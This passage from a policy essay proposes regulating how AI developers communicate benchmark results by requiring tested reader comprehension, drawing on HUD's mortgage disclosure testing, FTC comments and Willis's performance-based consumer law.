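HUD then revised the form over six rounds of testing between 2003 and 2007, and ran another round in 2008. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2008), when the form left out the broker's payment in one round, people understood less well that a higher interest rate should come with lower fees. So HUD kept the disclosure but worked on removing the bias. The finished form shows total charges on a summary page and describes the lender's payment on the next page as a credit that reduces the borrower's charges. HUD (2008) reported that people using the new form chose the cheapest loan nine times out of ten, whether it came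 from a broker or a lender.

That is about as well as the FTC's control groups did with no disclosure. The two agencies used different tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that HUD removed the harm without helping people find the cheaper loan. The FTC's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2008), written a few months before the final rule, still urged HUD to reconsider the broker disclosure and test alternatives.

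A brokers' association objected that HUD had not tested the form on real borrowers dealing with real lenders. HUD replied that few lenders would help test a form designed to reduce their advantage over customers. A disclaimer on AI results is easier to test realistically, because a regulator can add it to a copy of a public announcement and show that to readers without the developer's help.

### Rules that set a target for understanding

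A legislature could also require companies to make sure people understand, and let the companies choose how. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law*, the legal scholar Willis compares this to limiting a factory's pollution instead of telling it which filter to install. For example, a bank might have to show that at least 80% of customers who pay an overdraft fee knew about the fee and its amount when they decided to make the payment that triggered it. A bank that missed the target might have to return some of the fees, while one that exceeded it could wait longer for its next test. The OECD describes the same idea as a "customer confusion cap".

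This test differs from the "clear and conspicuous" standard because officials would question readers instead of judging the page. For AI results, the target would need two parts. For example, it could require that at least 80% of readers accept the main supported conclusion and no more than 20% accept the most harmful unsupported one. If the target covered only the unsupported conclusion, a developer could meet it by making readers doubt everything.

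The right target is not obvious. A standard for safety symbols requires at least 85% of people to understand a symbol and no more than 5% to misunderstand it in a critical way. But when regulators tested their own privacy notice, only just over 40% of people could use it to choose the bank that shared less information and give an accurate reason. A target of 80% may be unattainable for some claims. If Marlow could not get enough readers to understand "human-level insurance reasoning" correctly, it would have to stop using the phrase. This is arguably the rule's main advantage over a mandatory disclaimer.

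Willis proposes that accredited outside auditors do the testing. Companies would pay for it but would not choose their auditors, so the auditors would be less tempted to please them. AI developers would need a slightly different system, because there is no list of people who read a benchmark score, as there is of a bank's customers. Auditors could instead show a random sample of the public the developer's own announcement, headline and charts, since it would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for every headline a newspaper writes.

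Cost is a serious objection. Willis accepts that regulators would probably spend more on this system than on ordinary disclosure rules, and suggests paying for small companies' tests or exempting them. The expense looks modest for a large AI developer. Testing 1,155 readers for ten minutes each would take about 190 hours of their time, and one researcher at the FTC workshop said she could collect a study's data online in an afternoon. A small research group that publishes many evaluations would find repeated testing harder to afford.

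Companies could also game the test by teaching readers the expected answers without helping them understand the result. Factories did something similar when early pollution rules relied on ground-level monitors, building taller chimneys that lowered the readings without reducing the pollution. Willis suggests mixing in questions about things the company does not do and wording some questions so that "no" is correct. A regulator could also change the questions and keep them secret, just as evaluators keep benchmark tasks private. A company could still avoid the test by publishing fewer results, so the rule would work best alongside a duty to publish.

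The hardest objection to answer for AI is that testing may be too slow. Willis discusses the risk that comprehension rules would hold back new products because customers need time to understand them. Willis answers that companies could at first steer a new product towards customers it suits, but an AI developer cannot choose who sees a public score. The results also change quickly. METR revised its time horizon method or its warnings four times in 2026, so an annual audit could approve wording for a measure that no longer exists.

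Testing a reusable format would reduce this problem. If readers understand "decided 262 of 300 prepared claims correctly and 38 wrongly", a developer could probably update the numbers without a new test. A new test would be needed if the kind of task changed, or if the score rose so high that readers began to ignore the failures. The regulator should also retest the format from time to time, because readers may get used to it or learn more about AI.

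Willis suggests trying such a rule first in settlements and court orders against companies that have misled customers, before applying it to everyone. The FTC ordered Workado, which had advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate, to have evidence for its future claims. A similar order could also require a company to show that most buyers understand which kinds of text an accuracy figure covers.
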